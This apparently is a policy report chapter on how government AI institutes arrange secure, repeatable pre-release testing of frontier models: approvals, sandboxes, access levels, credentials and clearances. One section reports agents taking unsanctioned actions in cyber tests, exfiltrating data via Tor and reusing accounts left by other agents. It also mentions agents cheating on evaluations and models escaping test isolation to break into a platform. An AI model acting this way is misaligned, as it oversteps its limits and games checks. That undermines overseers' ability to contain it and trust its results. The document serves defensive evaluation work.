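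An authority to operate commonly lasts three years, though an agency with good continuous monitoring can keep one without a fixed end date. Under NIST's guidance, events that prompt an earlier review include new software or hardware, a change in the kinds of information on the system, a move to another building, a serious new threat and the arrival of a new authorising official. A new AI model could involve several of these. A short check may be enough if Heron stays on the developer's servers, because the institute's system has hardly changed, but installing Heron on the institute's own machines adds a large and unfamiliar piece of software.

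One agency can accept another's security assessment, which officials call reciprocity. The second agency reuses the evidence, but its own official still decides whether the risk is acceptable for its purposes. For cloud services, a 2022 law requires agencies to presume that an assessment under the federal cloud programme, FedRAMP, is adequate. For other systems, officials often repeat one another's work, and in 2024 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks directed the Pentagon's branches to reuse existing assessments.

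Classified systems go through similar steps under stricter rules, and the intelligence agencies have their own directive. Both the computer and the room need approval. For rooms that handle the most sensitive intelligence, an accrediting official must approve the walls, locks, alarms and shielding before anyone can work there.

Britain has moved from one-time accreditation to continuous assurance. Under the Secure by Design policy, central government departments make a named senior person responsible for each digital service's security risk, and the team must keep showing that its controls work for as long as the service runs. The Ministry of Defence replaced its accreditation process with a version of this approach in 2023. For UK AISI, the responsible person would normally come from the institute or its parent department. NCSC advises on the risk but doesn't usually take responsibility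 for it. Secret and top secret systems have tighter requirements, including approved encryption.

British approvals have no standard duration or expiry date either. The person who owns the risk reconsiders the approval after a significant change, a new threat or an incident. A second department can reuse the first one's evidence, but it has to accept the risk itself. In both countries, a test environment can be permanent, but its approval depends on a particular official's view of how people will use it.

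### What a permanent environment saves

Suppose that approving a new test system takes 120 days, and checking whether a new model fits an existing approval takes three. An institute that built a system for every model would miss Heron's release on day 60 even if it started on day 0, while one with a permanent system could easily finish the check within the 30 days of setup. The realistic saving is less than the 117-day difference, because any sensible institute would reuse an approved system. But it might still ask the authorising official about every change. If each signature takes two weeks, the institute can save that time by getting routine changes approved in advance, such as a new endpoint from a developer it already works with.

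Classified testing has more to gain from standing arrangements because a secure room can take more than a year to build and approve, and few evaluators could wait that long to test a model. According to NIST, CAISI's May 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, so classified tests would probably use other agencies' rooms and networks.

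A classified test of Heron could work in three ways. The developer could copy the model onto a classified government network, where evaluators can ask it questions that contain secrets. The government could approve a secure site at the developer or its cloud provider. Or evaluators could ask Heron unclassified questions and carry the answers into a classified room, where experts compare them with what the government knows. The last option is the easiest to arrange, since moving ordinary text onto a classified network is much simpler than moving anything off it. But evaluators then can't ask questions whose wording would reveal a secret.

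A government agency can test a copy of the model on a government network. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, did this in 2024 when it tested Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment. This option saves the most time on later models, because the secure room, the network and the specialised chips are already there. It also gives the developer the most reason to fear, because the weights leave its control even if evaluators only send prompts, and it may have no cleared employee who can confirm that the government has deleted the weights.

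A permanent environment costs money even when nobody is testing. The government has to guard it, patch it and replace its chips as models grow. IFP, an American think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, while the Associated Press puts it at $10 million. IFP estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year for the AI readiness work that the AI Action Plan gives it. On either budget, CAISI could hardly afford a large classified facility of its own. Sharing one with a richer agency would be cheaper, but CAISI would have to wait its turn.

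### Access that outlasts the test

The main objection to a standing arrangement is that it creates the access persistence that the RUSI taskforce warns about. If evaluators keep their accounts from one model to the next, a password stolen between tests may still work when the next model arrives. People also change jobs and keep logins they no longer need. An intruder can collect answers slowly enough to avoid attention. Permission to test Heron can also expand into permission to look at whatever the developer is working on.

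A rough measure of exposure is the number of open accounts multiplied by the days they stay open. If ten evaluators test four models a year for 14 days each, accounts that close after every test are open for a total of 560 account-days. Ten accounts that stay open all year total 3,650, about six and a half times as many. The difference in risk could be smaller, because a stolen account is of little use when it doesn't give access to an unreleased model.

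The environment and the terms should be permanent, but the credentials should expire after each test. Heron's accounts close on day 44 under the model schedule, and a later model needs new ones. The environment, the contract and the evaluators' clearances, which take months to arrange, all stay in place. Issuing new credentials to people both sides have already approved should take hours or days. Hurel and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with controls against persistence that include automatic expiry, regular checks for dormant accounts and contract clauses that end access on a fixed date.

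This answers most of the objection, though it works well for evaluators' accounts and less well for the underlying system. Administrators need access between tests to maintain the servers, and automated software often has its own keys that nobody remembers to cancel. Hurel and colleagues rate persistence as a high risk for computing infrastructure and note that this access is the hardest to detect and revoke. The developer can help by closing the network link from its own side when a test ends, so an intruder in the institute's system finds nothing connected to it.

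Evaluators may also still hold copied material after their access expires. The institute may keep transcripts for years to compare Heron with later models, and those transcripts may include working attack code. If the weights are on a government network, closing the evaluators' accounts doesn't remove the weights. The agreement needs separate rules for transcripts and weights, such as encrypted storage for dangerous outputs and witnessed deletion of the weights.

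Strict expiry also makes retesting harder. If the developer changes Heron on day 50, evaluators will want to repeat some tests, but their accounts will have closed. The schedule could let a manager on each side reopen the same accounts for a few days without a new security review. An institute that wants to keep checking a model after release would need longer access, but by then the public version is no longer secret, so only the reduced-safeguard version needs the tightest limits.

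### The UK AISI tests of July 2026

Hurel and colleagues focus on people who misuse access or make mistakes with it. They mention misbehaviour by the model itself as a separate category but mostly set it aside. Two months after they published, a model's misbehaviour caused the best-documented security incident in government AI testing.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. The comparison involved seven models and 122 runs. The models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The institute found no resulting harm.

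UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them to stay away from real people. The agents had not broken out of their isolated machines or attacked the institute's own systems. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. The prompt only partly explains the behaviour, because agents did the same in some runs with correct instructions.

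Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and the other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. The sample is small, and the runs were not independent, since some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. But all seven models worked in the same research environment, so an approval that lapses only when the hardware or software changes would have remained valid throughout, even though the risk rose sharply when a more capable model arrived.

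UK AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning. According to its blog, it reported a week before the incident that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In April it had described an agent inside an isolated test machine that worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity.

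OpenAI had a similar problem. According to eWeek, it disclosed on 21 July that its models had exploited an unknown flaw in their test infrastructure, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The isolation failed in that case, whereas UK AISI's agents used the connection they had been given.

The AI Security Institute has changed both how it runs tests and the computers it uses. Internet access used to be normal for cyber ranges, but staff now have to justify it for each evaluation. Live monitoring can block an agent's actions as well as flag them, and evaluators check that a task can be solved by the intended route. The institute did this work with support from NCSC and described it as the first phase.

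Most testing resumed about nine weeks after the incident. If Heron's developer had offered the model for high-risk cyber tests on 1 August, the tests would have come too late for a release on day 60, regardless of any standing agreements. When every company's models go through the same permanent environment, one incident can delay testing for all of them, a weakness that tends to be overlooked because of the savings.

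### What has to be approved again

In October 2026 CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued joint guidance on such incidents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing isolated test environments. The guidance is voluntary and aimed especially at models that are unreleased or have reduced safeguards, according to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026). Most of the models the two institutes test before release fit that description.

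NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices covering incident preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. It applies when an agent takes significant action outside its limits without instructions from its operator or an attacker. The limits can be implicit, so UK AISI's incident would count even though nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. Near-misses count as well, and organisations should have criteria for recognising them.

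Several of the practices would have made the July incident less likely or less serious. Agents should reach the internet only through a monitored gateway, limited where possible to a short list of permitted sites. Operators should tell them clearly what is out of bounds and be able to stop them quickly. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure, meaning machines that operators discard after a task. The institute can do this with a permanent environment by keeping the approved design and building a fresh copy for each test, so that one model can't find what another left behind. Discarding the machines would not have removed the accounts that agents created on outside websites, which is another reason to restrict internet access.

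NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in a system's configuration. Checking a system against last year's models therefore does not show that it will contain this year's. The standards are changing too. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that future work includes updating the agency's general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents. Institutes that follow those guidelines may have to revise their procedures even if their computers stay the same.

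A workable approval would name the conditions under which it applies. It might cover any model from an approved developer if agents have no open internet access and their cyber abilities don't exceed those of models the institute has already handled safely. A model outside those limits would go back to the authorising official. The cyber limit is hard to apply before testing, because nobody yet knows how capable Heron is and the developer's own results may be incomplete.

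The institute could deal with this by testing in stages. Evaluators could spend the first three days of Heron's 14-day window running it in a fully closed environment, which the standing approval already covers, and go on to riskier tests if the results stayed within the limits. If Heron proved much better at hacking than its predecessors, the official would have to decide whether the existing controls were strong enough. Only the most dangerous tests, which would also be the most important for such a model, would have to wait for that decision, while evaluators continued with work that needed no outside connection.

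## Working access to each new model

When the lawyers and security staff have finished, Heron still runs only on its developer's servers. Nobody at the institute can send it a prompt until engineers on both sides connect it, a job known as provisioning. Permanent infrastructure makes this much easier, because the test software, the isolated machines and most of the connection can stay in place between models. But each model has its own settings and faults, so someone has to confirm each time that evaluators are testing the right version in the right condition.

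### Preparing the versions

Heron's schedule lists the release candidate with safeguards on and a helpful-only version. The developer will have the release candidate anyway but may have to build the helpful-only version specially. It can save a copy before harmlessness training, the stage that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, or train the refusals out of the finished model. Either way, the developer needs engineers and computing time shortly before a launch, when it has little of either to spare. Switching off the separate filters that scan prompts and answers is much easier because it only requires changing a setting.

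If the helpful-only version arrives on day 37 instead of day 30, evaluators can spend the first week testing the release candidate's safeguards, but then have only a week to find out how much Heron could help an attacker. They could try to get past the release candidate's refusals instead, but if the model then performed poorly, the cause could be either its limited ability or a weak attack.

A rushed helpful-only version of Heron will also be less capable than the public version if the developer damaged the model while removing the refusals, or started from an earlier stage of training. Evaluators will then underestimate the danger. A developer that made a helpful-only version of every model as a routine part of training would avoid most of these problems.

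### Opening the connection

The developer then opens an endpoint for each version, issues credentials and sets usage limits. An ordinary customer account suits this work badly because the developer's systems may store the evaluators' prompts, flag their requests for malware and suspend them. Its staff therefore have to exempt the evaluators' accounts, or the evaluators may lose access during their first serious cyber test.

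*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists many of the practical problems that evaluators run into, including "crushingly low rate limits" and software bugs that appear only after hours of testing. Very large, slow models cause further bugs, such as server timeouts. The authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, two private evaluation organisations, and rely partly on direct experience. The list is therefore good evidence of what goes wrong, but it doesn't show how often.

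Low usage limits slow testing most when evaluators test agents, because every action an agent takes needs another prompt. If Heron tries 100 hacking tasks ten times each, and each attempt takes 200 actions, the test needs 200,000 prompts. The evaluators have 14 days. The test would take four days at the 50,000 prompts a day in Heron's schedule, but 40 days at 5,000 a day.

Testers with a small computing allowance would have to make fewer attempts or stop each one early, which can change the result. UK AISI reported in summer 2026 that raising the cap on agents' computing changes the capability it measures and how fast the frontier appears to move. The effect of a limit meant to protect the developer's servers can therefore be mistaken for a weakness in the model. The institute has since released optstop, a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. This makes a small allowance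 go further, but it can't help if the allowance is too small for even one long attempt.

The developer also has to turn off logging if it has agreed to. Brundage and colleagues say that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on evaluation data. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip, might one day let each side keep its secrets from the other. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

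### Tools and documentation

At a minimum, evaluators need Heron's system prompt (the standing instructions given to it before each conversation) and a list of the tools it can use. If users will get Heron with a code editor and web search but the endpoint offers only the bare model, evaluators have to build substitutes, and Heron may use these worse than the tools it was trained with. Charnock and colleagues note that the software around a model can change its performance significantly even when the model stays the same.

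The developer's own test results can help the institute find mistakes in its test setup. Suppose a model scored 62% when the developer ran a public test of 200 questions, but scores 40% when the institute runs it. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the engineers should look for a wrong setting before anyone writes a report. The AI Security Institute asks developers for their results so that it can calibrate its tests in this way. Documents alone are rarely enough for a model that is still changing, and the Institute also asks for regular technical discussions with the developer's staff before and during testing.

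### When the model changes during the test

A developer may update Heron halfway through the test to fix a bug. Brundage and colleagues also describe providers that switch to a weaker or compressed model when their servers are busy, without telling anyone. If that happened on day 36, the evaluators would have a mix of results from two models and might never find out.

Evaluators can guard against this by asking the same questions every day and comparing the scores. The method misses small changes unless there are many questions. With 200 questions and a usual score of around 60%, a drop of less than about ten percentage points is hard to tell from chance. Detecting a two-point drop takes about 25 times as many questions, or 5,000, which is a tenth of Heron's daily allowance. AL2 access would let evaluators run the check with far fewer questions, because the probabilities Heron assigns to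 possible next words can shift even when its answers stay the same.

The simplest protection is a frozen version that the developer promises not to change until day 44. The developer then has to run it alongside the newer version, and may end up releasing a different version from the frozen one. But the evaluators' results all apply to the same model, and a short retest can cover the changes.

### How Inspect connects a test to a model

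UK AISI does most of its side of the work in Inspect, the testing software it released as open source in May 2024. According to the documentation, *Inspect*, a test has three parts. The dataset contains the questions or tasks, with the right answers or grading instructions. The solver determines how the model attempts them, for example by answering directly, criticising its own first answer or working as an agent with tools. The scorer grades the result, either by comparing text or by using another model to grade it.

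None of these parts is specific to one model. An evaluator can run the same test on a different model by changing the model's name in the command and supplying the right access key. Inspect works with the main developers' interfaces, and engineers can write extensions for others. A chemistry test from last year can therefore run on Heron without anyone rewriting it.

Tests of agents also need an isolated workspace, or sandbox, where the agent can run commands without harming anything else. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) describes this setup. Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends Heron a task over the connection to the developer. Heron replies with a command, such as a scan of a practice network. Inspect runs it inside the sandbox and returns the output to Heron, which chooses its next command. This continues until Heron finishes or reaches a limit, and the scorer then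 checks whether Heron succeeded.

Heron stays outside the sandbox, so an agent that searches the sandbox should not find Heron's weights or the key to its endpoint. But Inspect has to process Heron's output, and UK AISI acknowledged that an agent might in future use its output to attack Inspect's code.

The toolkit offers three kinds of sandbox. Docker Compose runs small sets of containers, which are lightweight isolated environments, and Kubernetes manages larger and more complex ones. Proxmox creates full virtual machines, which are harder to break out of and suit high-risk tests. Evaluators choose separately how far to restrict the agent's tools, host computer access and network access. The July 2026 incident resulted from the network setting, not a broken sandbox.

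Other evaluators have adopted the software, and UK AISI helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research adopt the sandboxes. UK AISI reported in June 2026 that Apollo gave up its own test framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, because Inspect offered features that "would take us months to build ourselves". A developer that has made its models work with Inspect for either UK AISI or CAISI has probably done much of the connection work for the other.

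### What a new interface or ability forces evaluators to rebuild

If the next model from Heron's developer also takes text and returns text, the institute can keep the datasets, scorers, sandboxes and the link to the developer. A new kind of interface is harder to accommodate. For example, the next model might be a service that runs its own tools and directs smaller agents on the developer's servers. Its commands would bypass Inspect, so the institute's sandbox could not contain them and its logs would not show them. Evaluators would have to either persuade the developer to send the commands through the institute's system or rely on the developer's isolation and records.

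A new ability can make old tests useless even when the connection works. Once a model solves every task in a set, the scores can't show how much better its successor is, so experts have to write harder tasks and work out how well people do on them. The sandbox may also need strengthening. In March 2026 UK AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether an agent can break out of a container. Running it on each new model is an easy way to check that the usual containers are still strong enough before riskier work begins.

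### The institutes' computers

UK AISI described its permanent infrastructure in its Engineering Playbook, which it published in June 2026 after two years of building. The playbook divides the infrastructure into five layers:

| Layer | What it does | Use for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Runs and scores tests with Inspect | Chemistry and cyber tests |
| Isolate | Contains agents, with stronger barriers for riskier work | Practice networks for hacking tests |
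| Connect | Passes researchers' calls to developers, keeps records and controls costs | The link to Heron's endpoints |
| Run | Gives researchers machines, data and computing power | Analysis of the results |
| Scale | Hosts the largest open-weight models | Comparison with public models |

The Connect layer saves the most setup work because new credentials for Heron can go into one controlled system instead of onto every researcher's computer. Managers can also see who is using them, and whoever runs such a system can shut it off for everyone at once. After the July incident, the institute disabled all users' access to the models it had been testing, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

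UK AISI also checks its infrastructure between tests. In July 2026, its engineers described using frontier models to search the research platform for configuration mistakes.

Heron runs on its developer's machines, so the institute needs computing power only for the sandboxes, the grading models and the analysis. It needs a supercomputer only if it wants to host an open-weight model of similar size for comparison. The British government spent £225 million on a supercomputer in Bristol, which the website tech-for-dev links to UK AISI's experiments. But even that machine can't run Heron unless the developer hands over the weights, so more public computing doesn't free an institute from the developer's usage limits.

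NIST has described CAISI's computers in much less detail. The centre has a small budget, so it has good reason to use free software and let developers pay to run their unreleased models.

### NIST's evaluation platform

In July 2026 NIST launched a permanent test platform called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division, not CAISSI, runs it. Outside organisations supply private datasets, each with a task, and developers submit models for testing. According to NIST's road map (2026), keeping the data hidden means no model can have trained on it.

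NIST's launch announcement (2026) says the first three tasks all involve analysing images. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny structures that trap single electrons), 10,000 on checking variants in human genomes and 3,000 on recognising public safety events. At launch there were results for only one model, an open-source example from autumn 2025. NIST plans to expand in four phases and eventually hopes to run hundreds of tests automatically.

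AITE saves setup work by requiring every model to fit the same interface. An organisation that adds a dataset doesn't have to arrange a separate test with each developer. NIST's *FAQs* say that any model that fits the interface and meets the evaluation criteria can enter, and that NIST will protect submissions as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material that isn't secret.

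The platform would be a poor place to test Heron before release. NIST publishes the results with the names of the model and the organisation that submitted it, and tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. A developer with a secret model and a launch date could not accept either condition. Also, none of the first tasks measures help with cyberattacks or weapons. But CAISSI could adopt a similar fixed interface for its routine tests and save custom engineering for agents and reduced-safeguard versions.

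### How much access evaluators get

Heron's schedule gives evaluators more access than many outsiders have had. Charnock and colleagues examined published reports by companies and evaluators, and found that evaluators often could only send prompts and read answers, with little technical information and only days to work. No company appeared to have given evaluators more detail about training data than AL1 calls for. The survey covers only public information, so some companies may have given more without disclosing it.

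Brundage and colleagues describe the deepest access they knew of in January 2026, in tests by the two institutes, METR and Apollo. Evaluators could send prompts, read the chain of thought and use helpful-only versions of the models. They also saw limited documentation, conducted one staff interview and received private assurances from companies on particular points.

Developers have been more open with their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, details of how the filters worked, their known weaknesses and the scores they produced. Whittaker also notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that developers provided deep access for this work. They had a clear incentive, since they can fix a weakness in a filter quickly.

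UK AISI's reports show how access limits what evaluators can conclude. In November 2025 it published alignment tests of three Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5, whose results don't necessarily hold for the version Anthropic released. In early 2026, the institute and the security company Irregular found that evaluators need large computing budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyber tests, so a low score from a short test is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

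Charnock and colleagues recommend matching the access level (AL) to the model. AL1 may be enough for a minor update, while a significant jump in capability calls for AL2 and an even larger jump calls for AL3. To reduce the work for developers, they suggest common standards for evaluations and a dedicated liaison at the company. They also point out that extra documents help little if evaluators have no time to read them.

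Their view that developers could already provide AL2 has some support, since companies have at various times offered fine-tuning, word probabilities and some control over how a model picks its words. Offering all of these for an unreleased model is harder, especially if the developer has to build the fine-tuning service in the same month as the launch. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, so a developer may reasonably want a new security check before it moves an evaluator from AL1 to AL2.

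### Keeping access after release

Brundage and colleagues argue that a single test before release goes out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose that auditors check each part of a company as often as it changes. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, respond to events such as a new release or a serious incident, and use automated checks for changes in how a model behaves. They would record the model version and safety settings each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse if these changed significantly. Brundage and colleagues admit that nobody has agreed how large a change must be for a finding to lapse.

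Brundage and colleagues' proposal goes well beyond the standing agreements that institutes have today. A review lasting several years, with full access to the models and authority to examine anything, appears only at the third of their four levels of assurance. They say that level is at least very difficult to achieve now and estimate, with great uncertainty, that it would cost several million dollars a year. CAISSI could afford very few such reviews. Brundage and colleagues would in any case leave most auditing to private organisations under public oversight, because they doubt that governments can build and keep enough expertise.

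An institute could adopt the automated checks without the rest. After release, anyone can buy access to Heron, so the institute could ask its daily questions through an ordinary customer account. This would create little security risk, and it would show what customers receive, which an evaluator account might not. If the scores moved sharply, the institute could ask the company to reopen access to the helpful-only version for a few days. The main weakness is that the institute couldn't use a customer account to check models the company uses only internally.

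### A checklist for Heron

The checklist below covers the steps for connecting Heron, from the institute's permanent equipment to the last login. The final column gives a simple test of whether each step worked.

| Step | How often | Passes when |
|---|---|---|
| Install Inspect, the sandboxes and a system for controlling calls to models | Once | A practice test runs from start to finish on a public model |
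| Write the tests and scoring rules | Once, then updated as models improve | Scores on public models match earlier results |
| Make Inspect work with the developer's interface | Per developer | One of the developer's public models answers through it |
| Exempt evaluators from logging and automatic suspension | Per developer | A flagged request goes through, and the developer confirms that it kept no text |
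| Name a technical contact on each side | Per developer | Both can be reached at the weekend |
| Prepare the helpful-only version | Per model | It answers what the release candidate refuses and does as well on harmless tests |
| Open the endpoints and issue credentials | Per model | Each approved evaluator can reach both versions |
| Set usage limits | Per model | An hour of testing at full speed produces no rejected requests |
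| Supply settings, tools, documents and internal results | Per model | The institute can reproduce one of the developer's scores |
| Check the sandbox | Per model | Heron can use its tools but can't reach the internet |
| Record scores on the daily questions | Per model | A second run gives similar scores |
| Close the accounts | Per model | A login on day 45 fails |

Suppose the endpoints open on day 24. On day 25, Heron scores 40% when the institute runs a test on which the developer reported 62%. The developer's contact discovers that someone has set Heron to its lowest level of reasoning, and after the setting is corrected, it scores 60%. On day 27, the helpful-only version refuses a third of the chemistry questions because one filter is still on, and the developer takes until day 29 to remove it. Testing starts on day 30 as planned. When the developer's next model arrives with the same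 interface, the first five steps are already complete, but the engineers still have to check for mistakes like these.

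## Evaluators cleared before the model arrives

The developer can issue logins for Heron only to evaluators whom both sides have approved. That approval requires the government to decide that it can trust the person with secrets, the developer to agree to let that named person test its models, and a manager to decide that the person needs to see Heron. The government's decision can take eight months, far longer than Heron's 30 days of setup. But it doesn't depend on Heron, so an institute can get it long before a developer offers a model.

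### What each approval covers

Before the government grants a security clearance, investigators look for debts, crimes, foreign ties and lies on the application form, since these could make someone careless with secrets or open to blackmail. Even the highest clearance doesn't let its holder read every secret document. The US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, counts people eligible to see secret material separately from those who currently have access to it, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform of federal vetting.

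The developer also wants to know whether the chemist owns shares in a rival, used to work for one, or is testing a competitor's model in the same month, and a clearance doesn't cover any of this. Under a standing agreement, the institute could give each developer a list of evaluators with their past employers and financial interests. The developer could approve the list once and then review only additions, though it may still want to reconsider the list for an unusually sensitive model.

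Staff can't get permission to see Heron until the model exists. A manager puts the chemist on the need-to-know list because her tests require the helpful-only version, and takes her off when they end. Secret tests need a separate permission, often from another agency that wrote the questions. She might be allowed to use Heron but not to read those questions, in which case someone else has to run those tests. The institute can prepare by keeping a roster for each type of test, so that on day 0 the manager only has to confirm names.

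Many evaluators don't need a clearance. CAISSI's own evaluations are unclassified, and the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page says some of its roles require no vetting. Someone running ordinary hacking tasks on Heron may need only the developer's consent and a place on the list. Slow clearances delay only tests that use secret material.

### Clearance levels and how long they take

In the United States, Secret and Top Secret clearances matter most for this work. Investigators rely mainly on records for a Secret clearance, and for Top Secret they also interview the applicant and people who know them. An adjudicator then decides from the evidence whether to grant the clearance. To see intelligence about sources and methods, a person needs another approval in addition to Top Secret. The Department of Energy grants its own clearances for nuclear weapons data.

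Britain has more levels. Everyone with access to government assets goes through the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), which checks identity, right to work, employment history and unspent convictions but isn't formally a clearance. The British rows below follow the government's guidance *National security vetting*, updated in September 2024.

| Clearance | What the holder may see | Main checks | Official time |
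|---|---|---|---|
| US Secret | Secret material | Criminal, credit and other records | 85 days |
| US Top Secret | Top secret material | The same, plus interviews with the applicant and others | 148 days |
| UK Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Material of value to terrorists; some guarded sites | BPSS, criminal and Security Service records | Target of 25 days |
| UK Security Check (SC) | Secret material; top secret material occasionally, under supervision | The same, plus credit and financial history | Target of 25 days |
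| UK Developed Vetting (DV) | Top secret material, regularly and without supervision | The same, plus a full review of finances and interviews with the applicant and referees | Target of 95 days |

The Enhanced Security Check falls between SC and DV and is for posts that handle secret codeword material or use certain sensitive computer systems. An institute might use it for staff who need access to a few secret tests but don't regularly do top-secret work.

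The American times come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) and cover January to March 2026. They measure the fastest 90% of cases, from the start of the paperwork to the final decision, and each covers a whole risk tier, not just one clearance. Both times are much shorter than a year earlier, when the higher tier took 201 days or more, but they are still about twice the government's targets of 75 and 40 days.

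Contractors wait longer than other applicants. Applicants from American defence companies wait an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance and 197 days for Secret, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. These averages include the slowest cases, so part of the gap between contractors and other applicants comes from how officials measure it. For Top Secret, the investigation takes 97 days and adjudication, including the wait for an adjudicator, takes another 126, so hiring more investigators would not help these applicants much.

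All figures for clearance times deserve some suspicion. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites a 2023 review of seven intelligence organisations in which inspectors found that several had recorded or reported their times inaccurately, and that the seven did not all use the same method to calculate them.

Britain publishes targets for vetting times but not the actual times. UK Security Vetting (UKSV), the agency that does most of the checks, aims to finish 85% of CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 85% of DV cases within 95 days, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). It finished only 7% of DV cases on time in April 2022, and 15% of CTC and SC cases that September. In *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025), Dan Jarvis, the minister responsible, told Parliament that a recovery programme had ended in April 2024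 and that UKSV was consistently meeting its targets. He repeated the assurance in April 2026, in *Defence* (2026), but declined to release detailed figures on national security grounds.

Even if UKSV meets its 85% target, a small team can still face delays. If four new evaluators apply and each has an 85% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all four do is only about 52%. Departments can ask UKSV to put up to 3% of their requests in a faster queue, and the National Audit Office found that priority cases came much closer to their target even when the ordinary service was failing. An institute that tests unreleased models has a good claim to some of the places in that queue.

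None of these times fits comfortably into Heron's schedule. An evaluator who applied on day 0 could have an SC by day 25 if all went well, but a DV would take until day 95 and an American Top Secret clearance until day 148, almost three months after Heron's planned release on day 60. No company would delay a commercial product that long for one chemist's clearance. Without cleared staff, the institute would leave out the secret tests.

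### Working before a clearance is final

American agencies can let people start work after a preliminary determination based on a clean application form, fingerprints and a few checks especially likely to reveal problems. Between April and June 2026, these determinations took an average of 24 days in the higher-risk tier and 11 in the moderate tier. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of workers start without waiting for a final decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data.

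Staff who start work before their investigation is finished still need an interim clearance to see secrets. This gives them access to most material at the level granted, but the exceptions are awkward for AI testing. Under the rules for American contractors, an interim Secret clearance doesn't cover nuclear weapons data, intelligence about sources and methods, or special access programmes. Officials can also withdraw it as soon as something worrying turns up. An institute could use staff with interim clearances for a conventional cyber test, but it would be unwise to make them essential to Heron's tests.

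Britain gets some of the same effect by clearing people in stages. A person who has passed only BPSS can, in exceptional cases, see secret material under supervision and with written authorisation, and a person with SC clearance can occasionally see top secret material. The AI Security Institute's 2026 advertisement for a *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* makes appointment conditional on SC clearance and also requires the researcher to go through DV. If the institute lets new researchers start once they have SC clearance, they can spend the months before DV clearance writing tests and working on less sensitive models.

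### Moving a clearance between agencies

Borrowing an evaluator who already has a clearance should be much quicker than clearing a new one. American policy requires agencies to accept each other's clearances and to decide within five business days, with exceptions including interim clearances and old investigations. Transfers inside the Department of War take about two days. Officials don't yet have a reliable figure for transfers between departments, the kind CAISSI would need if it borrowed a Navy cyber specialist.

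A British clearance can also transfer with its holder to a new post, but the department responsible for that post sets the level required. The chemist may therefore keep her SC when she moves to UK AISI and still have to wait for a DV.

British officials review an SC clearance after at most ten years and a DV after at most seven, though the department can set a shorter period. The United States has largely replaced periodic reviews with continuous vetting, in which computers check criminal, financial and other records and alert security staff to anything new. This avoids the predictable delay of a scheduled review, but an alert can cause a delay at any time. ClearanceJobs reports that company representatives complained at a 2026 meeting with officials that an unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new programme, and that nobody has committed to a deadline for resolving alerts.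 If an institute has only as many cleared chemists as it needs, an alert could keep one of them from working on Heron when it arrives.

### Foreign nationals and contractors

Only US citizens can normally get an American security clearance. A 1995 executive order lets agencies give foreign nationals with special expertise limited access to secrets for a particular project. The agency must have compelling reasons and be able to investigate the last ten years of the person's life, and it can't show them anything it couldn't release to their own country. This exception is too narrow to staff a team. CAISSI avoids the problem by requiring all its employees to be US citizens, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, but this excludes many of the world's AI researchers even from unclassified work.

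UK AISI hires people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsors visas. This gives it a much larger pool of candidates, but some recruits can't do work that requires a clearance they don't hold. Its careers page says CTC and SC clearance usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and DV at least ten. The chem-bio advertisement lists five years for SC, so the requirement can vary by post. The institute's older *Research Scientist* posting restricted who could apply because of the clearance the job needed.

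Peter Wallich, formerly a senior adviser at the institute, thinks this wastes talent. He told GovInsider, in *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, that slow, restrictive clearance rules can keep experts without a long history in Britain from sharing what they know in classified settings. The institute can partly work around the rules. For example, a Canadian engineer who arrived last year can build the test software and try it on harmless questions, and a cleared colleague can then run it with the secret questions. But if the software behaves strangely during that run, the engineer can't look at the output to find out why.

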